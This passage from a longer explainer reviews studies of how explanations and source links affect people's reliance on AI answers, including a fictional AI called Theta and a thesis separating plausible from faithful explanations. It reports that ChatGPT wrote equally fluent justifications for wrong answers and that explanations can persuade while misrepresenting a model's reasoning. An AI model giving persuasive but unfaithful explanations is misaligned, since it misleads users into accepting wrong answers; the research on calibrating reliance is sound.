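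Explanations from language models can have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

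The last two columns below give the share of final answers that were right. The figures for an AI that is right 90% of the time are calculated on the assumption that people would accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Final accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
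|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as better judgement would.

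Whether explanations or sources are more useful depends on how often the AI is right. Explanations mostly make people accept more of its answers, which helps when most of them are right. At the rates in the table, sources alone lead to better final answers than explanations alone if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time, and worse ones above that. But even if the AI were right 90% of the time, people in all four conditions would do worse than someone who accepted every answer.

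The explanations gave people little help in telling right answers from wrong ones because the explanations for both read equally well. The researchers generated them by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a fluent case for each. Without sources, participants rated Theta's justification 5.52 out of 7 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

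### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when using them to check the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the task alone. On this view, people who accept an answer without checking it may be making a reasonable choice about where to put their effort.

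Suppose an aid is wrong 20% of the time, and a user who acts on a wrong answer loses 10 points. Solving the problem alone always gives the right answer but takes effort worth 3 points. When the aid is wrong, a user who checks its explanation will spot the error and must then solve the problem alone.

| What the user does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unchecked | 20% × 10 = 2.0 |
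| Solves the problem alone | 3.0 |
| Checks an explanation that takes 3 points of effort | 3 + (20% × 3) = 3.6 |
| Checks an explanation that takes 1 point of effort | 1 + (20% × 3) = 1.6 |

The user does best to check the answer when the explanation is easy, but to accept it unchecked when the explanation is difficult or absent. A larger penalty for mistakes also makes checking more worthwhile. If the penalty were 20 points, a user who accepted the answer unchecked would lose 4 points on average, and even the difficult explanation would be worth checking if the user could not solve the problem alone for a loss of 3.

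One of Theta's wrong explanations was unusually easy to check because it contradicted itself. It put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions like this, and participants accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

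The contradictions seem to have helped, but they arose by chance rather than by design. They appeared in the answers to only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants also accepted more than two-thirds of the answers that contradicted themselves, so they often either did not notice the conflict or did not act on it. A newer model might contradict itself less often but still give some wrong answers, and readers would then have fewer clues to the errors.

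Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source link and 1.1 minutes when links were available but they opened none. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The links may not account for the whole difference, because people who chose to open them may have been more careful anyway. Even people who opened a source did not answer correctly most of the time, although the researchers found that the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

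In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students each make 200 choices of unmanned vehicles for missions, using an aid whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. In half the trials, the display showed only how the aid weighted factors such as fuel use. In the other half, it also showed which conditions the aid had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With this added explanation, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

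The time saved suggests that the fuller display made checking easier. Students could compare the aid's reasoning with the vehicle data and conditions already on screen. But such displays do not always help people reject bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their group's earlier experiments, the improvement came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In another study, by Bhaskara and colleagues, a fuller display made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

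The students' experiment also tested whether labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident would prompt people to check the doubtful ones. Participants relied less on recommendations with the weaker label, but they rejected more correct ones as well as more wrong ones, and the labels brought no overall improvement.

### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in July, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations that these studies tend to mix. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. It has utility if it helps people do what they are trying to do, such as decide whether to rely on an answer. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while giving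 a false picture of the model's decision.

Which of the three qualities a person needs depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to check a single answer can use an unfaithful explanation if it contains facts that they can verify. Theta's population figures revealed its mistake about Brazil whether or not the model had used them to reach its answer. Someone who wants to learn where a model tends to fail needs a faithful explanation, because a plausible story about one answer is not a reliable guide to how the model will handle the next question. A structural lesson like the nine-minute video can be accurate about the model in general and still meet neither need.
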